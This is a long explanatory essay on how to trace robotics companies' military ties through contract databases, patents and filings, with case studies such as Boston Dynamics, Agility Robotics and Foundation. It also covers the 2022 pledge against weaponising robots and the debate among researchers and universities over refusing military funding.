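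Dickmanns's career allows such a comparison. While the research ministry and Daimler-Benz were his main partners, his cars drove on motorways. *Time line "Road vehicles with the sense of vision", UniBwM* records that from 1993 his group also fitted out a cross-country vehicle with the defence industry. In 1996 he ended the work with Daimler-Benz and joined a project of the American and German defence ministries to build a scout vehicle that could use minor roads, cross open country and avoid ditches. The problem changed when the sponsor changed, as the weak form of the claim predicts. But by his account, money was not his only reason for the move. Daimler-Benz wanted simple cameras for driver assistance, while Dickmanns wanted a general vision system that worked on any ground, which the defence ministries were willing to fund.

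## How to tell whether a robotics company has military ties

Dickmanns wrote openly about his move from Daimler-Benz to the defence ministries, but companies often say less about their customers. A person deciding whether to work for a robot maker, invest in it or buy from it may have little more than its website to go on. A military tie is any link between a robotics organisation and armed forces, through research money, sales, ownership, investment, resale or shared technology. Nearly every maker of mobile robots has a tie by that definition, because so many use spinning lidar or the simulator that DARPA helped to pay for. It is therefore more useful to find out what kind of tie a company has, how old the tie is and how much money is involved.

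The date of the evidence matters for a company like iRobot. The government's list of small-business awards has 30 entries under its name, but iRobot sold its defence unit in 2016 and now belongs to a Chinese manufacturer of vacuum cleaners. A job seeker who checked only the list would mistake it for a defence contractor.

### The kinds of tie and the records that reveal them

| Kind of tie | Where to look | What the record can miss |
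| --- | --- | --- |
| Past research money | SBIR award list, patents, acknowledgements in scientific papers | work that the founders did at a university |
| Current contracts | USAspending (the federal spending database), the Pentagon's daily contract announcements | subcontracts and secret work |
| Sales to armed forces | USAspending, company filings, customer pages | foreign forces, very small purchases |
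| Resale by distributors | press releases from distributors and from firms that combine other makers' robots | buyers the distributor does not name |
| Owner's arms business | the parent company's annual report | shareholders with small stakes |
| Investors | stock-exchange filings, funding announcements | the people behind an investment fund |
| Shared software and parts | software licences, manuals, parts makers' customer lists | nearly everyone who downloads free software |

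Databases list an award under the company's name at the time, so a search should include former names. iRobot's early contracts, for example, are under IS Robotics. Foundation, a San Francisco company that makes humanoid robots, is harder to trace. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that it had recently signed a $24 million Pentagon contract. Two months later, *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) said the contract reportedly came with Foundation's purchase of Boardwalk Robotics in 2024. If so, a search for Foundation alone could miss the original award, and the contract is older than "recently signed" suggests.

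Patents are a good source for older ties. When a company patents an invention it made with federal money, American law requires the patent to mention the government's support, usually with the contract number. A patent from the years when DARPA was paying for the PackBot may therefore name a contract that is missing from USAspending, which covers contracts only from fiscal 2008.

The Pentagon's daily announcements cover only contracts of $7.5 million or more, which leaves out most awards to young robot companies. USAspending includes much smaller ones. A contract there often has a ceiling, the most that the government may order under it, which may be far higher than the sum the government has committed. *Navy expands contract ceiling for AI-enabled repair robots* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Navy had raised the ceiling for Gecko Robotics, which makes wall-climbing inspection robots,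 six months after choosing the company. A higher ceiling suggests that the Navy expects to order more, but the company receives no income from the increase until the Navy places orders.

A robot maker can also depend on the armed forces without selling them anything. HII, which builds warships for the Navy, signed agreements with GrayMatter Robotics and Path Robotics in August 2026. According to *HII Inks Agreements With GrayMatter, Path Robotics* (Edwards, 2026), the two could together receive up to $900 million of shipbuilding work over seven years, or about $129 million a year. Because the customer is a private company, the agreements are not government contracts, and the place to look for them is HII's own announcements.

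Company filings, where they exist, are the most reliable source. An American company with listed shares has to publish audited accounts, warn investors of its main risks and disclose any customer that provides a tenth or more of its revenue. iRobot's prospectus gave the federal share of its sales to a tenth of a per cent. Most robot start-ups are private and publish none of this. Smaller clues can help with them, such as job adverts that require a security clearance, or the reports that lobbyists must file when they try to influence a defence spending bill.

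Investors are a looser tie, because someone who owns a few per cent of a company may have no say in who its customers are. But an investor with political connections may matter more than the size of the stake suggests. Foundation's backers include Eric Trump, the President's son, who is also its chief strategy adviser. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) describes a wider pattern among companies the President's sons have invested in. The pattern doesn't show that the connection won any particular contract, and Foundation's contracts may predate the election.

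Military ties are easiest to overlook in companies that make parts. Of the five winners of the Army's 2026 contest for humanoid robots, only one is known for a complete robot. InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists among the others RAS Labs, which makes fingertip sensors that detect pressure and slipping, and Velocity Explorations, whose software turns a commander's instructions into actions for a robot. Fingertip sensors are also useful in warehouse robots, and a customer who buys them for that purpose has no reason to check the Army's list of winners.

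### A humanoid robot at an Air Force depot

In December 2026 Agility Robotics, an Oregon company that makes a humanoid robot called Digit, became a supplier to the US Air Force through an award to another company, Asylon. Asylon already used drones and robot dogs to inspect aircraft at the Warner Robins Air Logistics Complex in Georgia. Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) describes an SBIR award of $1,999,698, dated 1 December, for an 18-month project called "Humanoid Robotic Fleet Management". Asylon will add Digit to the software that assigns jobs to its other robots. The project aims to let one person supervise five or more robots and to cut the time inspection tasks take by up to 50 per cent.

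A search for Agility in the SBIR award list would not show this contract, because Asylon is the recipient. USAspending lists some subcontracts, but only those the main contractor reports. The surest way to find Agility's part is to read the two companies' joint announcement of 3 December.

The announcement needs checking against the award, however, because its headline called the contract "multi-million-dollar" and the award is $1,999,698. *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections* (South, 2026) repeated the description, and a photo caption in the article describes Digit as a robot the Air Force "is buying". According to Nexithon Technologies, the Air Force is paying for software and for connecting the robots, and may never buy a Digit. The companies have not disclosed how much Agility will receive. SBIR rules normally require the winner of a Phase II award to do at least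 half the work itself, so Agility's share is probably less than $1 million.

The Digit contract shows how little an empty search result proves. "None found" means only that one database has no award under one name for the years it covers. The company could still be a subcontractor, sell through a distributor, supply a foreign army or do secret work. A military unit trying out a small robot dog may also pay for it with a government credit card, and purchases of a few thousand dollars don't normally appear in the contract database. A "none found" entry should give the date, the names searched and the records checked, so that somebody else can repeat the search later.

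### Boston Dynamics, from BigDog to Hyundai

Boston Dynamics is a good company on which to try the method because it has had four owners and a long record. Marc Raibert founded it in 1992 to build on his university work on hopping machines, and much of its early business was military. Its DI-Guy software put moving human figures into military training simulations. In 2005 it introduced BigDog, a four-legged robot that could carry about 150 kilograms over ground too rough for wheels. DARPA paid for BigDog, which had roughly the same job as the mechanical elephant the agency had abandoned during the Vietnam War.

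DARPA and the Marine Corps funded a larger successor, the Legged Squad Support System. The Marines took it on exercises but shelved it in 2015 because its petrol engine was loud enough to give away a patrol's position. DARPA also paid for the first Atlas humanoids, which it lent to teams in its disaster-response contest. Boston Dynamics clearly developed its best-known early robots with military research money.

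Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013. It said it would honour the existing military contracts but did not plan to become a military contractor itself. Anyone who checked Boston Dynamics in 2014 would have found a current DARPA contract and an owner that wanted no more of them, so either fact alone would have been misleading. In 2017 Google agreed to sell the company to SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which was not bound by Google's policy.

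Hyundai Motor Group of South Korea acquired 80 per cent of Boston Dynamics in a 2020 deal worth about 1 trillion won. In July 2026 SoftBank used its right to sell Hyundai the last 9.65 per cent (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*). The largest shareholder, with 56.3 per cent, is an investment firm owned by Hyundai Motor, Kia and the parts maker Hyundai Mobis. The group's chairman, Chung Euisun, personally holds 22.5 per cent.

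This ownership is also a military tie. The group includes Hyundai Rotem, which builds tanks, and Kia, which makes military trucks as well as family cars. Arthur (2024), in *South Korean military paves way for robotic vehicles in its ranks*, described Hyundai Rotem and its rival Hanwha Aerospace as competing to supply the South Korean army with robotic vehicles. This doesn't mean that Boston Dynamics works on those vehicles, but the group owns makers of both walking robots and unmanned military vehicles, and could have them work together whenever it chose.

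Boston Dynamics has the least control over military ties that arise through resale. In 2021 its four-legged robot Spot appeared in a French army exercise. The army had got it through a European distributor, and Boston Dynamics said nobody had told it about this use beforehand. Robots can also reach military projects through universities. The RoboScout team that won DARPA's 2026 contest for finding and treating the injured used three Spots, so Boston Dynamics' robots were again part of a DARPA project, this time because somebody else had chosen them.

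Hyundai's announced plans for Atlas are civilian. It intends to use the robot to sort parts at its car plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028 and to assemble them from 2030. Nam also reports rumours that Boston Dynamics will sell shares to the public in 2028, though Hyundai says it has decided nothing. If Boston Dynamics lists in the United States, it will have to file a prospectus like iRobot's, and outsiders will be able to see how much of its revenue comes from governments. Until then, they must rely on what Boston Dynamics, its customers and its owner announce.

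### The open letter of 2022

Boston Dynamics has made one public commitment about weapons that outsiders can check against its conduct. On 6 October 2022 it and five other organisations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree (Fortune, 2022). ANYbotics, which is Swiss, and Unitree, which is Chinese, make four-legged robots. Clearpath, which is Canadian, makes wheeled robots, mainly for researchers. Open Robotics maintains the free software ROS and Gazebo. Its *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) describes the letter as the result of discussions over the previous year.

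*An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities*, published by Boston Dynamics, firmly commits its signers not to "weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that makes them work, and not to support others in doing so. Its other promises are weaker. The signers will review what customers intend to do with the robots "when possible", and will "explore" technical features that might reduce the risk. A company could keep both of these promises without turning a customer away or adding a feature.

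The letter does not rule out military customers. A signer may sell an army a robot that looks for mines, photographs a building or carries medical supplies. It may also sell one that carries ammunition to a gun crew, since the robot itself is unarmed. Agility signed the letter, and its work for the Air Force doesn't break it, because Digit will help inspect aircraft. But some of those aircraft are F-15 fighters, and the purpose is to return them to service sooner. Someone who objects to helping an air force fight would object to this contract, but wouldn't learn of it from the letter.

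The letter also says that its signers are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations use for defence and law enforcement. This means that they are not criticising tanks, armed drones or police equipment that already exist, and it doesn't release them from their own promise. As worded, the promise bars Boston Dynamics from putting a rifle on Spot for the American army as well as for a private buyer. But the letter doesn't give a date for "existing", so a company that wanted a way out could argue in 2030 that armed robot dogs had become an existing technology.

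The term "general-purpose" is a larger loophole. The letter does not define it, so a signer could design a separate machine for military use and claim that the promise did not cover it. The letter also does not specify what counts as support. Repairing a robot that a customer has armed would probably count, but supplying the same customer with batteries is harder to classify. The letter provides for no inspector, penalty or procedure for removing a signer.

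Open Robotics promised not to support weaponisation, but the licences of its free software, ROS and Gazebo, let anyone use the programs for any purpose, so an arms maker can download them without asking. Open Robotics can refuse to help such a user, but it can't withdraw the software without giving up the open licences that thousands of civilian users depend on.

The signers were mainly worried about private individuals. They wrote that "untrustworthy people" might use robots to threaten others, and attributed recent public concern to a few people's "makeshift efforts" to arm robots they had bought. The fear was reasonable for companies that wanted to put robots in shops and homes, and it explains why a letter about weapons contains so little about armies.

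### Who arms commercial robots

In 2021 an art collective, MSCHF, had already mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot and let strangers control it over the internet, despite Boston Dynamics' objections. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* noted that Spot was among the robots in videos of unauthorised modifications. Arming a robot like Spot is not technically difficult, because the makers design these robots to carry other people's equipment. Spot has rails on its back for attachments and a software interface that lets them communicate with the robot. A buyer would need both to mount either a gas detector or a gun.

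The technical safeguards that the signers promised to explore are hard to build for the same reason. A walking robot can detect ten extra kilograms on its back by measuring the load on its legs, but the measurement is the same for a camera mast as for a rifle. A maker could program the robot to accept only approved attachments, but it would lose the researchers who build their own. It could also disable a robot remotely after seeing a video of misuse, but only if the owner still connected the robot to the internet.

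Armies also arm commercial robots, as hobbyists do, but with better equipment. In 2023 American Marines fired an anti-tank rocket from the back of a small robot dog that closely resembled the Go1, a cheap consumer model made by Unitree, which had signed the letter the year before. If the robot was a Go1, Unitree had not necessarily broken its word, since the Marines could have bought one from an ordinary shop. Within two months of the letter, Michigan Tech (2022) added to its page on the pledge that a Chinese company, which it did not name, had produced a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and could be dropped into place by a drone.

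Other makers have ruled nothing out. Foundation did not sign the letter, and its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has said that a robot entering a building first has to be "deadly", because enemies will not reveal themselves to a harmless one. Johnstone (2026), in *Eric Trump's Humanoid Robots To Be Used In Gaza Genocide*, an opinion piece hostile to the company, quotes a *Financial Times* report of 11 November on Foundation's talks with Israel's military. Foundation's president, Mike LeBlanc, said the talks were about supplying up to 1,000 of its Phantom robots, which would patrol tunnels under Gaza and might fight there. LeBlanc called the discussions preliminary, but the title of Johnstone's piece presents the robots' use in Gaza as settled. Pathak said in September that Foundation had put about ten robots into use in total.

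### Ten organisations in 2026

The table below applies the method to ten organisations that appeared in news of military work in 2026. Because they were chosen this way, the table cannot show what share of robot makers have military ties, but it does show how much those ties differ.

| Organisation | Product | Kind of tie | What the record shows | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agility Robotics | humanoid robots | supplier to a military contractor | Digit to join the inspection robots at an Air Force depot, December 2026 | Nexithon Technologies |
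| Asylon | inspection drones and robot dogs | current contracts | a reported $2.34 million in July 2026 and $1,999,698 in December | Nexithon Technologies |
| Boston Dynamics | walking robots | owner's arms business | Hyundai taking full ownership, July 2026 | Nam |
| Foundation | humanoid robots | current contract, foreign sales talks | $24 million Pentagon contract, two robots sent to Ukraine, November 2026 | Wilkins |
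| Gecko Robotics | wall-climbing inspection robots | current contract | Navy raised the contract's ceiling, October 2026 | Vincent |
| GrayMatter Robotics | robots that sand and finish surfaces | sales to a defence contractor | part of up to $900 million from HII, August 2026 | Edwards |
| Path Robotics | welding robots | sales to a defence contractor | part of the same $900 million, August 2026 | Edwards |
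| IHMC, a Florida research institute | humanoid robots | contest prize | a winner of the Army's humanoid contest, September 2026 | InternetUA |
| RAS Labs | fingertip sensors | contest prize, parts | a winner of the same contest | InternetUA |
| Velocity Explorations | control software | contest prize, software | a winner of the same contest | InternetUA |

The amounts are not comparable. Asylon's awards are sums the Air Force has agreed to pay, while the $900 million from HII is the most the two companies could earn. Foundation's $24 million Pentagon contract is real, but the company failed to pay its staff on time on 30 October 2026. According to Wilkins, Pathak had borrowed $4.6 million from the company before then. Job seekers could not have relied on the contract as a sign that the company was financially secure.

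Military work also varies in kind. GrayMatter and Path make robot arms that sand and weld warships, much as they would sand and weld products in a civilian factory. IHMC entered a humanoid with armour against bullets. Foundation's robots in Ukraine moved heavy objects, according to Pathak, or carried out reconnaissance, according to reports that Wilkins cites. An engineer might accept one of these jobs and refuse another, so would need to know what the robot does as well as who pays for it.

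### Why companies return to military customers

The armed forces once had to pay for a robot's development to get one. DARPA specified the size and weight it wanted, and iRobot built the PackBot. Now a unit can often start with a robot already on sale. An official at the Robins depot told South that the depot found Asylon at a technology showcase in 2025, where it was the only company to demonstrate aircraft inspection with both flying and ground robots. Its robots kept working in bad weather, and the company had already worked on military bases. *Asylon wins Phase Three contract for MARIA aircraft inspections* (Singsit, 2026) reported that robot inspections began early in 2026 and that Asylon won a contract for further development in July. The third phase of the SBIR programme, in which a firm has to find a buyer, had taken only months.

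The Army's humanoid contest worked in a similar way. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, wrote that it was meant to assess what commercial humanoids could contribute to future operations. Under the rules in the U.S. Army's *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*, both foreign and American companies could enter. The Army offered up to two prizes of $75,000 for complete robots and up to three of $30,000 for parts, a total of up to $240,000, plus up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. For these sums, it got to see the work of companies that had raised far more from private investors.

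The companies need the customers too, because very few others are buying yet. Agility had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025, according to its filing, as reported in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). That is a loss of about $384,000 a day, so one of the Army's $75,000 prizes would have covered less than five hours. Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies, less than a tenth of the previous year's total. Even a small part of the Air Force award would add a lot to its sales, but would barely reduce its losses.

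Agility's main support comes from investors. It began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 5 November 2026 after merging with a SPAC, a company formed only to take another business public. The Next Web's *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (2026) had put the expected proceeds at more than $620 million, including about $420 million from the SPAC's trust account. But shareholders could withdraw their money before the merger, and only about $164 million was left. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) gives the final total as about $465 million. Agility spent $111 million on its operations in 2025. At that rate the money would last about four years, but spending shows no sign of levelling off.

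Agility has commercial customers, including Toyota's Canadian factories and the logistics company GXO, and it reports more than $300 million in orders. Nexithon Technologies points out that the orders are conditional and come partly from related parties. Nexithon could find only one site that a customer had confirmed, while Agility counted nine. A factory manager wants a robot that already does the job for less than a worker costs. The Air Force is willing to pay for 18 months of work to find out whether the robot can do the job, which makes it a natural early customer for a machine that isn't ready.

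One military award also tends to lead to another. Asylon could skip the first phase of the December award because its contracts at Robins had already given it the working system the Air Force required. The companies plan to offer the service at other bases. The Pentagon's largest SBIR awards now go only to firms that already have a Phase II award and a buyer in the department. A company that took its first award to survive a year of low revenue could find five years later that its best prospects were all military.

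### What the companies say for themselves

The simplest argument is that the work is dull and robots would do it faster. Daniel Diez, Agility's president, said that depots "are designed around people" and that the work in them is demanding and repetitive. Antony McCarty of Asylon told South that a full manual inspection of a C-5, the Air Force's largest transport aircraft, takes four to six weeks, and that robots and software could cut it to hours or days. The contract's target is a much smaller cut of 50 per cent, which would reduce a four-week inspection to two weeks. Neither company has published results. Even the smaller cut would make mechanics safer, on military and civilian aircraft alike, because they would spend less time on lifts under the wings.

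Pathak's case for Foundation is about combat. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that "instead of dropping a bomb in a building" an army could send in humanoids that walked directly to the target. If that worked, it would spare people in the building whom a bomb would have killed, as well as the soldiers who would otherwise have gone in. iRobot also argued that the PackBot would spare soldiers, and it has a long record of doing so. But a PackBot at a roadside bomb has only the bomb to deal with, while a robot in an occupied building has to tell fighters from residents, which Phantom is far from being able to do. An army that can attack a building without risking its own soldiers may also choose to attack more buildings.

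He has also made a larger claim, that if the United States could show 100,000 working robots it would "end a lot of wars before they start". This is deterrence theory, and it may hold against an opponent with no robots of its own. Against one that could build as many, the same build-up would be an arms race, and Unitree, one of the world's best-known makers of cheap walking robots, is Chinese. Eric Trump appeals to the same rivalry when he says the country has "to win robotics". Both men would profit from a large order. That is no reason to dismiss their claims, but nobody has yet tested them with more than a handful of robots.

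The postcards soldiers sent Colin Angle are still better evidence than any of these forecasts, because they describe something robots had already done. The soldiers' robots had no weapons and very little autonomy.

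## Researchers, universities and countries that refuse military money

A few roboticists refuse military work even on unarmed robots, such as the PackBots sent to look for bombs. A 2014 KCUR public radio report described academic roboticists who had never taken military money as hard to find, and named Illah Nourbakhsh of Carnegie Mellon University as one of the few. Some universities also refuse military work, and Japan's national body of scientists has opposed military research since 1950. Some of those who refuse reject all military funding, while others consider only the purpose of the research or whether they may publish it.

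### Benjamin Kuipers and the cruise missile

Benjamin Kuipers, who finished his doctorate at MIT in 1977, studied cognitive maps, the knowledge of places and routes that people use to find their way around a town. He had done two years of civilian service as a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, but DARPA paid for his first year of research after the doctorate. When he looked for money to continue, the only agency interested "wanted to build smart cruise missiles", he recalled in The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War*. A missile flying low over a long distance faces much the same problem, because it has to work out where it is from the ground it passes. Kuipers dropped the subject and turned to artificial intelligence in medicine.

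He later explained his refusal in an essay, *Why don't I take military funding?*, and in lectures and interviews. His basic reason is that he is a pacifist and does not want his life's work to contribute to war. That rules out the missile, but not a robot that finds mines or a grant for treating wounds, and he has two more arguments for refusing those.

One argument for refusing military money concerns what happens to people who accept it. Kuipers told The Village Voice that he had watched several colleagues go through the same stages. A researcher starts on a harmless project. When the grant comes up for renewal, students depend on it, and the programme officer offers to keep funding the same work if the proposal uses a military example. At the next renewal there is less money for pure research, so the officer asks for an application that the armed forces need. Some years later the researcher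 is visiting commanders to convince them that the invention will help in the field. After a decade or two, Kuipers said, these researchers regard their younger selves as naive.

He bases this on the careers of colleagues he did not name, so it can't show how common the full slide is. But the mechanism is believable, because a programme manager controls the renewal, and since 1969 the Mansfield Amendment had pushed managers to ask for a military justification. Shakey's builders moved in the opposite direction, from a reconnaissance contract towards general research on planning, and DARPA stopped paying them.

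Civilian funders also try to change what researchers do. In *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think About Where We Get*, an article for fellow roboticists, Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019) give the National Science Foundation's robotics programme as an example. About 22 per cent of the pairs of co-authors it supported had not worked together before, and they welcome that influence. They ask why a military agency would be any different. On this view, every funder influences research, so the objection to military money is to the direction in which it steers the work.

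Kuipers also argues that refusing is a testimony, and he told Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, that "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". He agreed that military agencies pay for some virtuous research. But if he accepted those grants, he would have to explain each one, and nobody would notice the ones he turned down.

The refusal kept him from his subject for some years, but it did not end his career. By 1991 he had returned to the subject and was publishing on a method for robots to explore and map their surroundings. He became head of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997, and he now works at the University of Michigan.

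The testimony seems to have reached few people at first. Around 2003, about 25 years after Kuipers made his choice, The Village Voice asked Steven Aftergood, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, about researchers who refuse Pentagon money. He didn't know of any, and neither did the physicist Steven Weinberg, though Weinberg remembered many from the Vietnam years.

### What refusal cost others

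The same article profiled Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta who built a robot controlled by living rat neurons. The Navy's research office had long paid for work like his, and Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, offered him money. He turned Sandia down, avoided DARPA grants and relied on funding from the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and private foundations. His father had worked on a radar that mapped Venus, and Potter said the same radar now steers cruise missiles.

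Potter kept a note on his bulletin board with a dilemma adapted from the philosopher John Passmore. Researchers who take the Navy's money are cheating if they know their work will be useless to it, and must answer for the result if they know it will be useful. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who opposed the missile shield of the 1980s, was happy to accept the first half. He advised friends to take the missile-shield money and do useful physics with it, because otherwise somebody would waste it. The second half is a problem only if the result is bad, and an officer from the Navy's research office asked what could be offensive about artificial blood.

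Joanna Bryson, an artificial intelligence researcher, writes in *Why I took military funding* (2016) that she moved to England for a job largely because she would not work on battlefield robotics. She remembers battlefield robotics as the only thing the United States was funding in her area between 2000 and 2002. That can't be quite right for robotics in general, since Potter and Nourbakhsh were running laboratories on civilian money soon afterwards, but it may well describe what a new researcher looking for a first grant could see. In the counts of robotics papers by funder, the National Science Foundation is well ahead of the military agencies, so a roboticist who refuses Pentagon money can still apply to the largest single American funder.

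Refusing is harder for people without a laboratory of their own. Emily Hamner, a research assistant who built low-cost robots with Nourbakhsh, said she would judge a military project by its details. She would move to another area of computer science if the only way to earn a living in robotics were to train an armed robot to recognise human targets.

### The case for accepting

A roboticist who followed Kuipers's rule in 1998 would not have worked on the PackBot, and some of the soldiers who sent Colin Angle postcards might have died. This is the most serious argument against refusing all military money, because the benefit is already on record. Kuipers answers that a mixed message would persuade nobody, but his answer depends on his testimony doing some good elsewhere, which is much harder to show than a robot's success in finding a bomb.

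Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defends research on robots that shoot. In *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility*, Arkin (2011) argues that roboticists are complicit whether or not they take military money, because if an idea has value, "someone, someday, somewhere will put it to use in military systems". He concludes that they should work on making the outcome less bad.

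Arkin set out his reasoning in a longer essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He assumes that wars will continue. Soldiers commit atrocities out of revenge, fear, bad training or unclear orders, and neither law nor instruction has stopped them. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may have two seconds to decide whether to fire, because waiting could kill him. A robot need not protect itself, so it could wait until it was sure, risking only the loss of the machine.

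Arkin adds that robots have no anger or panic, and that designers can avoid the human habit of bending new information to fit expectations. He believes this habit contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could also have better sensors than people, and could report crimes by the soldiers beside them. If robots ever followed the laws of war better than soldiers do, he thinks armies might have a moral duty to use them.

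The case for armed robots depends on whether they can tell a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender. Arkin calls these difficulties profound and does not expect a solution soon. His own prototype ran only in simulation. Waiting before firing doesn't help by itself if the robot's software misidentifies someone with high confidence. A commander with few robots may also still order them to protect themselves.

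A second difficulty is that robots might lead to more attacks. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each raid, but an army that no longer risked its own soldiers carried out three times as many raids, civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin lists the lower threshold for war among the objections, but thinks there are good answers to it. He supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards, but thinks an outright ban is premature.

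Arkin's work also raises the question of whether a researcher can influence the armed forces from inside. The Army Research Office paid him $300,000 over three years for a project he proposed in 2006, according to Communications of the ACM, which said it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the result. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive restricting some kinds of lethal robot. Arkin considers it close to a moratorium, which he had hoped for, but nothing shows that his work led to it. He was still making his case in September 2014, when he told scientists at the Army's research laboratory that his concern was civilian casualties (McNally 2014, *Seeking the ethical robot*).

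The armed forces sometimes invite their critics. In *My life as a NATO collaborator*, Borenstein (1989), a pacifist at Carnegie Mellon, recalls telling an officer that some of his ideas were extremely dangerous. The officer replied that in that case he should come to the meeting. In 1968 DARPA gave money to Gene Sharp, a political scientist who studied how unarmed movements bring down governments. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, the science writer John Horgan calls this his favourite example of well-spent Pentagon money. Sharp received no federal support after that. When a defence contractor asked Horgan for ideas against terrorism in 2005, he suggested spreading Sharp's books, but the contractor rejected the idea as too political.

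Bryson eventually accepted military money as well. In 2008 she applied to the Air Force for a grant to study how cultures differ, because she believed that American planners' failure to understand this had led to many Afghan and Iraqi deaths. She still objected to battlefield robots. She judged funding by what the research would do, so she could take money from a funder Kuipers would have turned away.

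### University rules: purpose or publication

German universities that refuse military research usually do it through a civil clause, a rule that commits the university to research for civilian purposes only. The University of Bremen adopted one in 1986, and several dozen universities have followed. Because the clause restricts the purpose of research, it would have allowed Ernst Dickmanns's work on motorway driving for Daimler-Benz but not his scout vehicle for the American and German defence ministries, although he used the same methods for both.

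Dickmanns taught at a university run by the German armed forces, where a civil clause restricting research to peaceful purposes would make no sense. At other German universities these clauses are hard to enforce, because the constitution protects each professor's freedom of research and a committee has to decide the purpose of projects that could have both civilian and military uses. Political support for the clauses has also weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in 2024 Bavaria passed a law banning them at its universities.

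Widder and colleagues report that, under a Carnegie Mellon policy dating from 1988, researchers must by default be free to publish the results of sponsored work. The university allows restricted military research in its semi-autonomous units, and in ordinary departments by exception. Because the policy protects open discussion and does not oppose war, the university can apply it while the Pentagon pays for much of its research.

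Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science has debated the ethics of military funding, with a distinction drawn between weapons research and other military research. Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle that the university's robotics engineering centre worked on, counted as permitted because the university itself put no weapons on it. A civil clause would have excluded Crusher but not a secret project for a civilian customer, which Carnegie Mellon's default rule would exclude.

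American universities have often responded to protests against military research by moving it off campus rather than ending it. The Nation traces many of their separate military research centres to the aftermath of the Vietnam War, when administrators wanted classified research away from ordinary campus life. Two organisations important to robotics left their universities in those years. Stanford University gave up SRI in 1970 after student protests, but SRI's engineers continued working on Shakey with DARPA money for two more years. MIT turned its Instrumentation Laboratory into the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973. A quarter of a century later, Draper led one of the three teams that designed complete systems for DARPA's backpack robot programme.

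The Pentagon now wants to rebuild its presence on campus in fields such as robotics and artificial intelligence, where the military services believe they need to work with academic researchers.

### The boycott of KAIST

South Korea's leading technical university, KAIST, won DARPA's disaster-robot contest in 2015. Early in 2018, KAIST and the arms company Hanwha Systems opened a research centre for artificial intelligence in national defence. Korean media reported that KAIST was joining a race to develop weapons that could find and destroy targets without human control, according to The Engineer's *AI and robotics researchers call off boycott of KAIST*.

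Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence in Sydney, organised an open letter in response. The signers promised to boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gave assurances about the centre, Crowder (2018) reported. They had already asked for these assurances privately. Stuart Russell, one of the field's best-known researchers, was among the signers. The threat became public in early April, and the 56 researchers had withdrawn it by 9 April (Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018)).

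KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, ended the boycott by stating that the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots" and would do no research on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". He also said that the centre's work did "not target individual attacks" (reprinted in Future of Life Institute, 2018).

The boycott required little of the signers, since it lasted only days, and it led a university president to make a public promise. It is harder to say whether it changed any research. Shin said KAIST had never meant to build such weapons, and if so, the letter produced only a statement. The centre stayed open with the same partner. Like the robot makers' open letter of 2022, the promise restricts one use of the technology but does not rule out military customers. Shin did not define "meaningful human control", so it is unclear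 whether a missile that picks its own target after an officer presses a button would qualify.

### Campus disputes since 2024

Students have led the recent disputes, many of which began with the war in Gaza. In 2024, 63.7 per cent of undergraduate voters and 70 per cent of graduate student voters at MIT wanted the institute to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to the strongly partisan CovertAction Magazine. The magazine includes the roboticist Daniela Rus among its examples of professors who lent their skills to warfare. It also notes that MIT has previously cut ties with organisations linked to Russia's war in Ukraine and to Chinese surveillance of the Uyghurs, so MIT does accept that a funder's conduct can be a reason to refuse its money. But the votes concerned only the Israeli military, and cutting those ties would not affect MIT's funding from the Pentagon.

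At Cornell University, protesters disrupted a recruiting event with Boeing and L3Harris, and later a talk by Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Two other defence contractors, BAE Systems and Booz Allen Hamilton, sponsor research projects and a master's programme in engineering there. A column in The Cornell Daily Sun (2026) opposed cutting ties because the columnist feared that losing them could halt research, including non-military research, and raise tuition fees. If that is right, it also supports Kuipers, because his colleagues too found it hardest to give up military funding once students depended on it.

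Kuipers's present university, the University of Michigan, is in a dispute over a partnership it announced in 2024 with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. The university's STPP program (2026), which studies science policy, concluded that the partnership ties the university to the nuclear weapons programme even if its researchers work on other problems. It found that security agencies have long paid for research that looks unrelated to weapons because they expect to use it one day. The program also expects the money to pull scientific computing towards military interests.

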